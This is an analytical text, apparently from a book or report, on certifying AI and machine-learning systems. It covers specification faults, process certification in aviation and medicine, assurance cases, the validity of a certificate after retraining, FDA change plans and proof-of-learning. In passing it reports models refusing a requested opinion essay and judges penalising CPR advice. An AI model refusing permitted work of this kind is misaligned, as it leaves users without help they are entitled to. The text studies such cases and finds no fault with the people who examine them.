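A test can fail because of a flaw in the specification or in the model, and the remedies differ. An evaluator can first check whether any answer would have satisfied every clause of the specification. If so, the evaluator can then check whether competent readers agree on which answers do, and whether users would want those answers.

| Result | Example | Fault |
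|---|---|---|
| No answer satisfies every clause | Helping someone who may be a researcher breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks "assume best intentions" | Text |
| Readers disagree about whether an answer conforms | The science course without evolution | Text |
| Very different answers all conform | Asked how to make a gun for self-defence, some models only refuse and others add safety advice | Text, unless its authors wanted to allow both |
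| The answer breaks a clause, but users need it | Instructions for reviving somebody whose heart has stopped | Text |
| The answer breaks a clear and sensible clause | GPT-4.1 gives unrealistic guarantees although it should be "rationally optimistic" | Model |

A priority rule can resolve the conflict in the first row. If the safety rule outranks the assumption of good intentions, only a refusal conforms. The text is then consistent, though a genuine researcher may still be worse off.

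Agreement between models does not show that a specification is free of problems. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the Model Spec's rule that assistants should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, although accuracy is also one of the Model Spec's principles. OpenAI could resolve this by changing the models or by adding an exception to the specification, but a test cannot determine which it should do.

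A model can fail to meet a specification without anyone being at fault. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, refusals should be about one sentence long, without commentary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on this statement in SpecEval because many of its refusals were long, but Anthropic never promised to follow the Model Spec.

### For and against certifying specifications

Once a specification is certified, any maker can build to it without having it examined again. According to the Common Criteria, an evaluated profile is less likely to contain errors, ambiguities or gaps, and later evaluations can reuse the profile's evaluation results.

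The specification is open to public scrutiny. A nurse who reads that ".5 mg" is a permitted spelling can object before anyone has trained a model, but she could learn nothing from reading a list of weights. Retraining doesn't affect the specification's certificate. If a developer trains a new model every month, the text and the reasons for leaving some choices open stay the same, whereas test results from the old model may no longer apply.

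The main objection is that a specification can be sound even if no existing system meets it. For example, the clause "The software shall transcribe every dose correctly, however noisy the ward" is consistent and testable, and it clearly permits no wrong doses, but no speech recogniser meets it. Consistency requires only that a conforming system be logically possible, not that anyone know how to train one.

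A certifier could meet part of this objection by requiring the specification's writers to present at least one existing system that passes tests against it. Codec standards come with reference software, which serves a similar purpose. This requirement would rule out impossible demands, but a hospital buying a different model would still need evidence about that model and an assurance case connecting that evidence to the specification. The certificate should therefore state plainly that it covers no product. Otherwise, a seller could advertise "certified specification" and let buyers infer that the software follows it.

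### When a more exact text is worse

Making a clause more exact usually makes it easier to test. Whether it improves the system depends on which outputs the new wording excludes.

One statement in the Model Spec told models to try to prevent harm when somebody is in danger, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only "generic advice that is common knowledge". In SpecEval, judges failed several models for explaining how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), although CPR can save a life. The judges had little trouble applying the statement, but its wording excluded a helpful answer. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that such statements need more precision, which would help here only if it took the form of an exception for first aid.

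Making a specification easier to test can make it worse. Suppose the specification for a hospital's dictation software says "write doses in the form nurses expect". Assessors find this vague and replace it with "write every dose in milligrams". A doctor then dictates twenty units of insulin. Nurses measure insulin in units, but conforming software has to convert the dose to about 0.7 milligrams, which they would have to convert back before giving the injection. The original clause allowed the software to write "20 units".

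A fully formal specification can also be precise but wrong. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a benchmark for automatically generated specifications in the proof language Lean, therefore checks separately whether each one is formally valid, is equivalent to a reference specification and behaves adequately. It also records missing evidence separately from failure, which would be a good rule for certifiers too.

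Specification writers have no reference text to compare their specification with, but they can test a new wording on answers that users have already judged. Suppose doctors have read 100 answers to questions about emergencies and found 60 of them good. The old clause permits 90 of the answers, including all 60 good ones. A more exact clause permits 50, of which 25 are good. The new clause excludes 40 answers that the old one permitted, 35 of them good and 5 bad. The writers should reject it, even if every assessor would apply it in the same way.

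## Certifying the development process

A developer who trains a new dictation model every month needs new tests for each one, and a certificate for the specification doesn't cover any of the models. Certifying the development process seems to solve this problem, because the process can stay the same while the models change. A hospital would then trust a model because of how it was built, much as a shopper trusts organic carrots because of how they were grown.

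### Three things called process certification

People use the term for three arrangements that give a buyer very different evidence.

The loosest form of process certification covers an organisation's management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own management of AI and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it omits. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

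ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a maximum error rate for any model. An auditor can check that a company set a limit on wrong doses and followed its own procedure when a model exceeded it, but the company chooses the limit. Two companies can therefore hold the certificate even if one sells a much worse speech recogniser.

In aviation, authorities check that the makers of each product took the required steps. The standard for software is DO-178C (2011), from the American body RTCA. For a flight computer, an authority such as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews the software's development records and approves the software as part of the aircraft or equipment. The company must earn this approval again for its next product.

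The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to do this for medical software. Its Pre-Cert pilot began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would assess how well a company handled areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that passed could sell low-risk software without a review of each product and would get a shorter review for riskier software. In return, it would share data on how its products performed in use.

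The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. The pilot also covered too few products to show whether companies that do well in such an appraisal make safer software.

### How DO-178C works

Engineers assign software a level based on what would happen if it failed, from A, if a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, if it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

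Suppose a system must warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers turn this into a requirement that the software sound an alarm when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet and descending. They break this into requirements detailed enough to program from, and programmers write the code. At every step, the engineers record which higher-level requirement each new requirement or piece of code serves. By tracing these records in both directions, they can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

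Testers write their tests from the requirements, without using the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests reached. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the alarm, four tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With 20 conditions joined in this way, 21 tests are enough, while trying every combination would take 1,048,576.

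Suppose the programmers reused code from another aircraft and left in a line that silences the alarm at a certain flap setting. No requirement mentions flaps, so the tests probably never reach that line. The coverage measurement shows that the line was not run, and the engineers have to remove it or justify it with a requirement.

DO-178C states that reaching a software level implies no particular failure rate. Reaching level A therefore does not imply that the software fails at most once in a billion hours, which no feasible test could show.

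### Why tracing breaks down for weights

The program that runs a neural network consists largely of loops that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. A few images can be enough to execute every line. Testers could therefore reach full code coverage for a network meant to find runways in camera images without learning whether it can find them.

A network's behaviour is encoded in its weights, and engineers can't trace those to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing a standard for learned systems in aviation, describes this as a gap in current certification, since the machine develops the low-level design and people can't directly connect it to functional needs. In a network with ten million weights, no single weight implements a requirement such as "find the runway at night", and changing one may slightly alter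 the network's response to a great many pictures.

Engineers also can't use coverage measurements to find unintended behaviour in a neural network, as they could to find the leftover line of code about flaps. If the network has learned to look for a hangar that stands beside the runway in most training pictures, that behaviour depends on many weights, and measuring coverage doesn't show that any of them are unnecessary.

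Delseny and colleagues tried to trace how engineers' choices affect the safety of the system. They went through a typical training process and asked what could go wrong at each step. An engineer might set all the starting weights to zero, for example, which keeps most networks from learning properly. They found it intractable to work out how such mistakes would affect safety, so they instead examined the effects on intermediate properties such as robustness. This difficulty matters for process certification in general, because a certifier who can't connect a training step to the safety of the resulting system can't say how much that step is worth.

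### What learning assurance puts in its place

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed an approach called learning assurance. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which came out in March 2024, defines it as planned and systematic actions that justify confidence in two things: that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and copes with inputs it has not seen. The rest of the aircraft system still goes through the conventional process. For the runway finder, the steps would be roughly these:

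1. Engineers write the requirements and define the application domain, such as the airports, distances and weather.
2. They collect and label pictures, check that these cover the domain, and set some aside for testing.
3. They choose the type of model, the training objective and the measures of success.
4. They train the model and record the settings and versions they used.
5. They test it on new pictures and on pictures with disturbances such as glare.
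6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because rounding the weights can change its answers.
7. Independent engineers review the data and the training, and testers check the finished component against the requirements.

Engineers can trace requirements to data instead of code. If the domain has 4 kinds of weather, 3 kinds of light, 5 ranges of distance and 12 types of runway, there are 720 combinations, which an engineer can list without any pictures. A complete list shows that the developer looked for every combination, but later tests are needed to determine whether the model learned to handle them.

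EASA also want bounds on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. Such a bound would suit process certification well, because it can cover whichever model the training happens to produce. In the simplest case, training picks one of *M* possible models using *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every one of these models satisfies

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √( ln(*M*/*δ*) / (2*n*) ).

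A network with a million 32-bit weights can be any of 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ models. To bring the last term down to one percentage point, the developer would need about 110 billion examples. Researchers have found sharper bounds, but EASA acknowledge that methods for some of their demanding objectives do not exist yet. They therefore intend to start by accepting learned components only below levels A and B and, if the training data has no labels, only at level D.

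The rules are unfinished. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and opened it to comments for three months. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released new draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without a person present, with comments due by 12 August. EASA's (2026) paper for a September conference of aviation authorities still describes both texts as proposals.

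The joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is also late. The committee was formed in 2019 and received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page lists the reports with supporting information and worked examples as due in June 2027. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C.

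*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, sets out what evidence a developer should collect at each stage, from requirements to the converted model. It does not address the hard question of how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality.

### From the process to the model

A buyer who relies on a process certificate reasons like this:

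1. The developer followed the process.
2. Models that come out of this process have property *P*.
3. So this model has *P*.

Auditors can check whether the developer followed the process, although they depend on honest records. The French company PIP had a certified quality system while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and it hid this from its auditors for years.

The claim about what the process produces causes more trouble for learned systems. It is true only if every model the process could produce has *P*, whatever the random seed and anything else the process leaves open. If one run produces a dictation model that handles speech from masked doctors and another produces one that doesn't, the same certificate covers both, and a hospital can't tell from it which one it has bought. In the experiment with fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed, accuracy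 varied little on ordinary photographs but a great deal on pixelated ones.

Some properties hold for every training run by construction. If the developer kept a hospital's recordings out of the training data, no run will train on them, whatever its seed. If a hand-written line of code discards any dose above a fixed maximum, the software will never print a higher one, whatever the weights are. An auditor can certify such properties by examining the process and the hand-written code. But someone has to measure whether properties such as error rates hold across runs.

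### Training several times

The developer can run the whole process *m* times, and a tester can check each resulting model for *P*. If all *m* models have *P*, the rule from testing applies with models in place of recordings, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/*m* of future runs will lack *P*. The developer needs 59 runs to bring that bound down to 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

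If *P* is a number, such as accuracy, the tester computes the mean and the standard deviation *s* over the runs. The certificate can then promise

mean − *k* × *s*,

where *k* depends on the number of runs. With 50 runs and normally distributed results, *k* = 2.07 gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will do better than the promised figure. For the fifty image classifiers, that is 75.7% on ordinary photographs, hardly below the average of 75.9%. On pixelated ones it is 14.7%, five points below the average. A certifier could reasonably put the figure for ordinary photographs in a process certificate, but somebody who cares about pixelated ones should ask for results from the model on sale.

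Part of the spread between models comes from the test itself. If each model gets its own sample of *n* cases and is right with probability *p*, the variance that the tester observes is about

variance between runs + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

When a model with 95% accuracy is tested on 1,000 cases, sampling error alone gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. A tester who ignored this error might reject a process whose models are all equally good.

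The runs must also vary everything the certificate allows to vary. If the developer may collect new recordings or hire new transcribers, changing only the seed will understate the spread. If the developer normally trains twenty models and sells the best, training twenty and choosing the best counts as a single run.

Process certification is therefore slow and expensive. A developer who releases one model a month would take almost five years to release 59, so testing each model directly may be cheaper. A large language model can cost many millions of dollars to train, and nobody will pay for 59 training runs. The developer could instead fix the seed, the data and the hardware so that every run gives the same weights, but the certificate would then in effect cover only one model, and a tester might as well examine that model directly.

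A process certificate should cover only properties that hold by construction or that repeated training runs have shown to be stable. For any other property, a buyer needs evidence about the trained model itself.

### Process-based and property-based certification

Certification is usually process-based, meaning that the applicant shows it completed a prescribed process. Delseny and colleagues contrast this with property-based certification, in which the applicant shows that the product has a prescribed set of properties, however it was developed. The Federal Aviation Administration's Overarching Properties are an attempt to define such a set.

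The property-based approach avoids having to infer a model's behaviour from its development process, but someone has to prove that the list of properties is complete. For example, researchers proved, among other things, that a neural network for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft never advises unnecessary turns. But their method handles only properties that can be expressed as linear relations, and a network could have all the proven properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

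Satellite positioning in aviation already needs both approaches. It uses Kalman filters, programs that estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Their behaviour depends on data about the noise, so checking the code isn't enough, and the standard DO-229 prescribes detailed tests for this one function. Delseny and colleagues note that doing the same for learned systems would mean writing a standard for each function. That is feasible for runway finders but hardly for a general-purpose assistant.

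In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues propose examining the data, the training process and the model separately. They applied this to a malware detector, testing whether it could withstand attackers who disguise their malware. The training data passed because a check found no examples planted by an attacker. The training process failed because it lacked two techniques that are supposed to make models harder to fool. The model also failed, because it was required to catch more than 95% of the disguised malware and caught none.

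A certificate for the data alone would have been accurate, even though the detector missed every disguised attack. Anisetti and colleagues argue that the process result is still useful because it explains why the model failed. That is plausible, but to show it they would have had to train a second detector with the missing techniques and test it the same way.

### An assurance case for a pedestrian detector

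An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. It consists of a claim about a system in a particular setting, split into smaller claims with evidence attached to each. In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building assurance cases for learned components. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment, and each stage produces part of the argument.

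Take a car that must brake for pedestrians in city streets at up to 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react, it travels 6.9 metres before braking. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres to stop, which makes 20.7 in all. The engineers add a margin and require the detector to notice at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians before the car is within 25 metres of them. A sketch of the case might look like this:

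| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car can stop if the detector notices someone at 25 metres | Braking calculation and track tests | Wet roads |
| The data represent the people and streets the car will meet | Counts of pictures by age, clothing, light and weather | Labellers did not mark wheelchair users as pedestrians |
| The training process gives stable results | Miss rates from repeated runs | All the runs used the same pictures |
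| This model misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | The test pictures have the same labelling mistake |
| The car runs the model that the testers examined | Matching checksums and tests on the car's computer | A later update |

The car is safe in the intended sense only if all the claims hold. On a wet road with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 31 metres to stop. It would hit a pedestrian detected at 25 metres, even though that detection distance meets the specification. The engineers must either require earlier detection or exclude wet roads from the application domain.

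In this case, one mistake can also undermine several claims. If the labellers left out wheelchair users, the model may never learn to notice them, and the test will not count the ones it misses. The tester also needs to count encounters rather than camera frames, because frames from the same encounter are not independent.

In 2022, Markus Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the complete safety case. They kept the case manageable by limiting the system to a simple simulated environment. A case for real streets would need far more evidence for nearly every claim.

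Assurance cases are also prone to bias, because the people who write them usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A team had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed serious fire hazards, and that the people preparing it had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe. An assessor should therefore try to refute each claim, not just check that it has a document attached.

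### What process can catch that tests cannot

One good argument for process certification is that tests can't reveal very rare failures, so for the most dangerous systems there is hardly any evidence other than evidence about the process. A regulator who accepted only test results could not approve any flight-control software.

Good process also prevents errors that no test would find. With the labelling mistake, more tests using the same labels would score the model's error as correct, but a reviewer who reads the labellers' instructions might notice in ten minutes that they don't mention wheelchairs. Tests also depend on good process. A pass means little unless somebody kept the test recordings away from the training team and can prove that the tested weights are the ones in the product.

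Both arguments support examining the process, but neither justifies inferring how a particular model will behave from the process that produced it. Removing the labelling mistake makes every training run more likely to produce a model that detects wheelchair users, but how well a given model detects them may still depend on the random seed.

### Whether good processes make good products

There is some evidence that more mature development processes produce better conventional software. In a 2000 study of 30 products from one company, Donald Harter and colleagues found that products from more mature processes had fewer defects. The study covered a long period and did not assign processes at random, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

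Britain's Ministry of Defence had analysts examine software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. The software had already met DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Andy German reported in 2003 that the analysts had found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between level A and level B code. This casts doubt on how much the extra work for level A adds, but it doesn't mean that the standard is useless, since the two levels share nearly all their objectives.

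Aviation's safety record is also good, but redundancy, pilots and accident investigation all contribute to it, and nobody can say how much is due to DO-178C. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are the kind of failure one would expect the standard to miss. In both, software pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Tracing code to requirements can catch programming mistakes, but not mistakes in the requirements themselves.

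There is much less evidence for learned systems. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have been available for less than three years, and the aviation standard is still a draft. To find out whether certified processes work, researchers would need error rates from comparable products developed with and without them, but companies rarely publish these rates. The Pre-Cert pilot would have collected such data if the FDA had been able to carry it through.

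## Which model a certificate covers after retraining

Dictation software rarely stays as the assessor found it. Suppose an independent body has tested software built on a language model and certified that it gets at most one dose in 10,000 wrong. Over the next year, the developer makes five changes:

1. It moves the model to servers with a different graphics processor.
2. It compresses the model by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16.
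3. It fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further, on recordings from a heart clinic.
4. It trains a new model from scratch, with last year's recordings added to the data.
5. It rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every recording, so that doses appear in words instead of figures.

The developer keeps selling the software under the same name and showing new customers the same certificate. At some point the certificate stopped describing the software they buy, but people can reasonably disagree about when.

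### Same weights, same behaviour or same process

A certificate could last as long as the weights stay the same, as long as the behaviour stays within a tolerance, or as long as the developer keeps to the same specification and process.

| Change | Same weights | Same behaviour within a tolerance | Same specification and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| New processor | Stands | Stands if tests find few differences | Stands if the process allows other processors |
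| Compression | Lapses | Depends on tests | Stands if the process includes compression |
| Fine-tuning | Lapses | Depends on tests | Stands if the process includes fine-tuning |
| New training run | Lapses | Often lapses | Stands |
| New system prompt | Stands | Probably lapses | Lapses if the specification requires figures |

A certifier can easily check whether the weights are the same, but the new prompt changes every dose in the output without changing the weights. To catch such changes, the certifier can list everything that affects the output, including the code, the prompt and the processor. But then even a small security update can end the certificate, and the hospital has to choose between keeping its software certified and keeping it up to date.

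The behaviour rule needs a measure of difference. Let *d(f, g)* be the share of recordings for which models *f* and *g* give different doses. Whenever *g* gets a dose wrong, either *f* gives the same wrong dose or the two models differ, so

error rate of *g* ≤ error rate of *f* + *d(f, g)*.

A tester can measure *d* by comparing outputs, without listening to any recordings. If the old and new processors give the same doses on 30,000 fresh recordings, *d* is at most one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The software on the new processor then gets at most two doses in 10,000 wrong, provided the original certificate was correct.

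This test helps much less after a new training run. If the old model gets 5% of cases wrong and the new one gives a different answer on 5% of cases, the bound on the new model's error rate is 10%, even though the new model may be better than the old one. The test also counts corrections against the new model, because a model that corrects 40 of the old model's mistakes differs from it on at least 40 recordings.

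Small differences can also add up. If each of 20 updates differs from the one before on 1% of recordings, the last may differ from the certified model on 20%. A certifier who uses a tolerance therefore has to compare every update with the certified model.

Only the process rule automatically keeps a certificate valid after retraining. But a process certificate can cover only properties that every training run produces.

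The right rule depends on what someone wants to infer. An engineer who has found a fault and wants to know which hospitals have it should check which ones run the same weights, while a hospital that relies on last year's error rate should check whether the software still behaves the same way.

### Identity through trustworthiness contracts

Philosophers have long discussed what makes an object the same after its parts change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies one of their theories to the European Union's AI Act, under which certain unplanned changes turn a system into a new one. The theory, by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, identifies an artefact by its function and the setting in which people design and use it, rather than by its parts.

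For AI systems, Ferrario describes that setting in terms of commitments, such as accuracy, fairness or explainability. Each commitment has a contract, a document stating how and to what extent the system will meet it over time. Together, the requirements form the system's trustworthiness profile. A formula combines measurements of the system's performance into a trustworthiness level. A system persists from time *t₁* to time *t₂* if it has the same function, profile and level at both times. Two systems are the same at a given time if they share all three.

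Ferrario's main example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless because they are the same for every patient. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many doctors disagree. On Ferrario's account, the doctors are right unless the contracts provided for these changes in advance and the system's level of trustworthiness stayed the same.

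The condition on the level has odd consequences. Ferrario suggests a formula with a few plateaus, such as high, medium and low, so that small fluctuations don't matter. But by the definition, a system that rises from medium to high no longer persists, even if the developer only fixed a mistake. If the level falls on Monday and an engineer restores it on Wednesday, Wednesday's system is the same as Sunday's but not Tuesday's, although most people would say that one system broke and somebody repaired it.

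A combined level can also hide a dangerous drop in one of its parts. Suppose the level for dictation software is the average of two figures, the share of doses transcribed correctly and the share of transcripts that arrive within two seconds. The original scores 99% and 91%, and an update scores 94% and 96%. Both average 95%, but the update gets six times as many doses wrong. Ferrario defends combined levels, arguing that tracking each commitment separately would trigger needless reassessments, and wants providers to declare and justify how they weight the parts. A certifier could keep the combined level and add a minimum for each commitment that affects safety.

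The account has most trouble comparing two systems that exist at the same time. Ferrario hopes it will help authorities decide whether test results or corrective measures for one system also apply to another. But authorities can establish that two systems have the same level only by measuring both, and then they have little need to apply one system's test results to the other. For corrective measures, the account can give the wrong answer. Two rival recognisers with the same commitments and level count as the same system, although only one of them may confuse "fifteen" with "fifty". A copy of the faulty one with an extra commitment about speed counts as a different system, although it makes the same mistake.

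Ferrario offers the account as a way of thinking about audits, not as a tested procedure, and acknowledges that contracts have no standard template and that nobody can anticipate every permissible change. The account's most useful idea for certifiers is that a contract can specify in advance which changes a system can undergo and still count as the same system.

### Authorising changes in advance

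According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, so changes after approval generally require another submission. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

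The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things: the planned changes, the method for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their impact. The edition it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), illustrates them with software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The procedure has five steps:

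1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes and the performance that each should achieve. For example, retraining must lower the false alarm rate and keep sensitivity, the share of unstable patients that the software detects, within a stated margin of the original's. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.
2. **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data and keep test data away from the developers, what will trigger retraining, how it will test the result, and how it will install updates and inform users. The protocol sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has trained the new model.
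3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what happens if it makes all of them.
4. **Authorisation.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device.
5. **Use of the plan.** The manufacturer retrains and tests the model. If the model meets the criteria, the manufacturer updates the labelling and releases it. If the model fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the model.

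The FDA has in effect authorised a set of models:

{ *m* : *m* comes from the protocol and meets the acceptance criteria }.

None of the future models in this set exist when the FDA signs the authorisation, so it covers a specification and a procedure. Each new model has to pass its own test, so nobody has to infer its performance from how the manufacturer trained it, as they would with a pure process certificate.

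In another version of the alarm example, the retrained model turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The permission does not cover this claim, and the manufacturer has to make a new submission, because the plan included neither the claim nor a method for testing it.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should also check for gradual drift by comparing each new version with both the original and the one just before it. A competitor seeking clearance by showing equivalence has to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under the plan. Anisetti and colleagues argue that certification should steer how a model develops instead of just tracking it, and a plan with fixed criteria does this.

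The main weakness is that the manufacturer tests its own models. The FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate, though a manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law. The manufacturer may also repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, for example, a scanner was broken, but it can give a bad model a second chance to pass by luck.

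### An update to a lung classifier

The Fibresolve software analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air the patient can breathe out after a deep breath.

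The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears). Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1, which here meant showing that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. The makers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

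| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. They also include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. The published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones.

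The margin is generous enough that a version that detected 32% of cases instead of 41% would still count as non-inferior if a large enough test established those figures. If each update only had to stay within ten points of the one before, three updates could reduce sensitivity from 41% to just over 11%. The plan therefore also needs its fixed minimum of 30%, which prevents this.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets easier cases. The makers kept these patients out of the training data, but if they test every future version on the same group, they may gradually learn what passes on that group.

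With version 2, "the certified model" may also refer to more than one set of weights. The product falls back on version 1 when a patient's forced vital capacity, a breathing measurement, is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. One authorisation covers both models.

Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. The samples differ, since 168 devices would be a low total for 2024 if the FDA authorised 794 in three years. Dabek and colleagues regard the low uptake as a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody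 has identified yet.

### Tying a model to a certified process

A change plan or process certificate covers a model only if the model came from the authorised procedure. A buyer can't tell whether it did from the weights alone. The FDA relies on the manufacturer's records, but cryptographers and machine learning researchers have developed methods that require less trust.

The quickest check uses a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. The certifier publishes the hash of the weights it tested, and the hospital computes the hash of the weights it received, which takes about a minute for a 14-gigabyte file. If the values match, the files are the same. The hash doesn't show where the weights came from, and it changes if somebody just saves the same numbers in another format.

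A developer can also hash the training data, training program and system prompt, and sign a statement that this program produced these weights from this data. The signature proves who made the statement, but an auditor has to check the training to find out whether the statement is true.

An auditor can train the model again with the same data, program and random seed and compare the weights, but this takes as much computation as the original training, and honest developers can fail the check. Different processors round numbers differently, as with JPEG AI's decoders, and training amplifies the difference because each step starts from the result of the previous one. The auditor therefore can't tell an honest developer who used different hardware from a dishonest one by comparing the final weights.

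In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning as a way around this. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used between saves. The auditor picks some of the intervals between saves, repeats the training steps from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. Rounding differences grow little over a short interval, so a small tolerance is enough.

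Repeating fewer stretches saves the auditor work but weakens the evidence. If a developer has faked 5% of the stretches, an auditor who repeats 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If the developer has faked only one stretch in 1,000, perhaps to add forbidden data, repeating 59 gives about a 6% chance. The developer also has to store the records, and 1,000 saved copies of a model with seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 terabytes.

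The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for honest rounding differences, which also gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Within two years, other researchers had shown that it was possible to produce records that passed the check without doing the training described in them. Proof-of-learning is therefore reasonable evidence against careless mistakes, such as shipping the wrong file, but weak evidence against determined cheating.

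Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed in 2024 how to do without the tolerance. The developer computes each step more precisely than necessary and then rounds the result. If one processor gets 0.12341 and another 0.12342, both round to 0.123, and the difference disappears before it can grow. Rounding alone fails only near a boundary, where 0.12349 rounds down and 0.12351 rounds up. In such cases the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. On three types of graphics processor, the auditor's weights matched the developer's exactly for an image classifier and a small language model. The method slows training, needs extra storage and requires the auditor to repeat the training.

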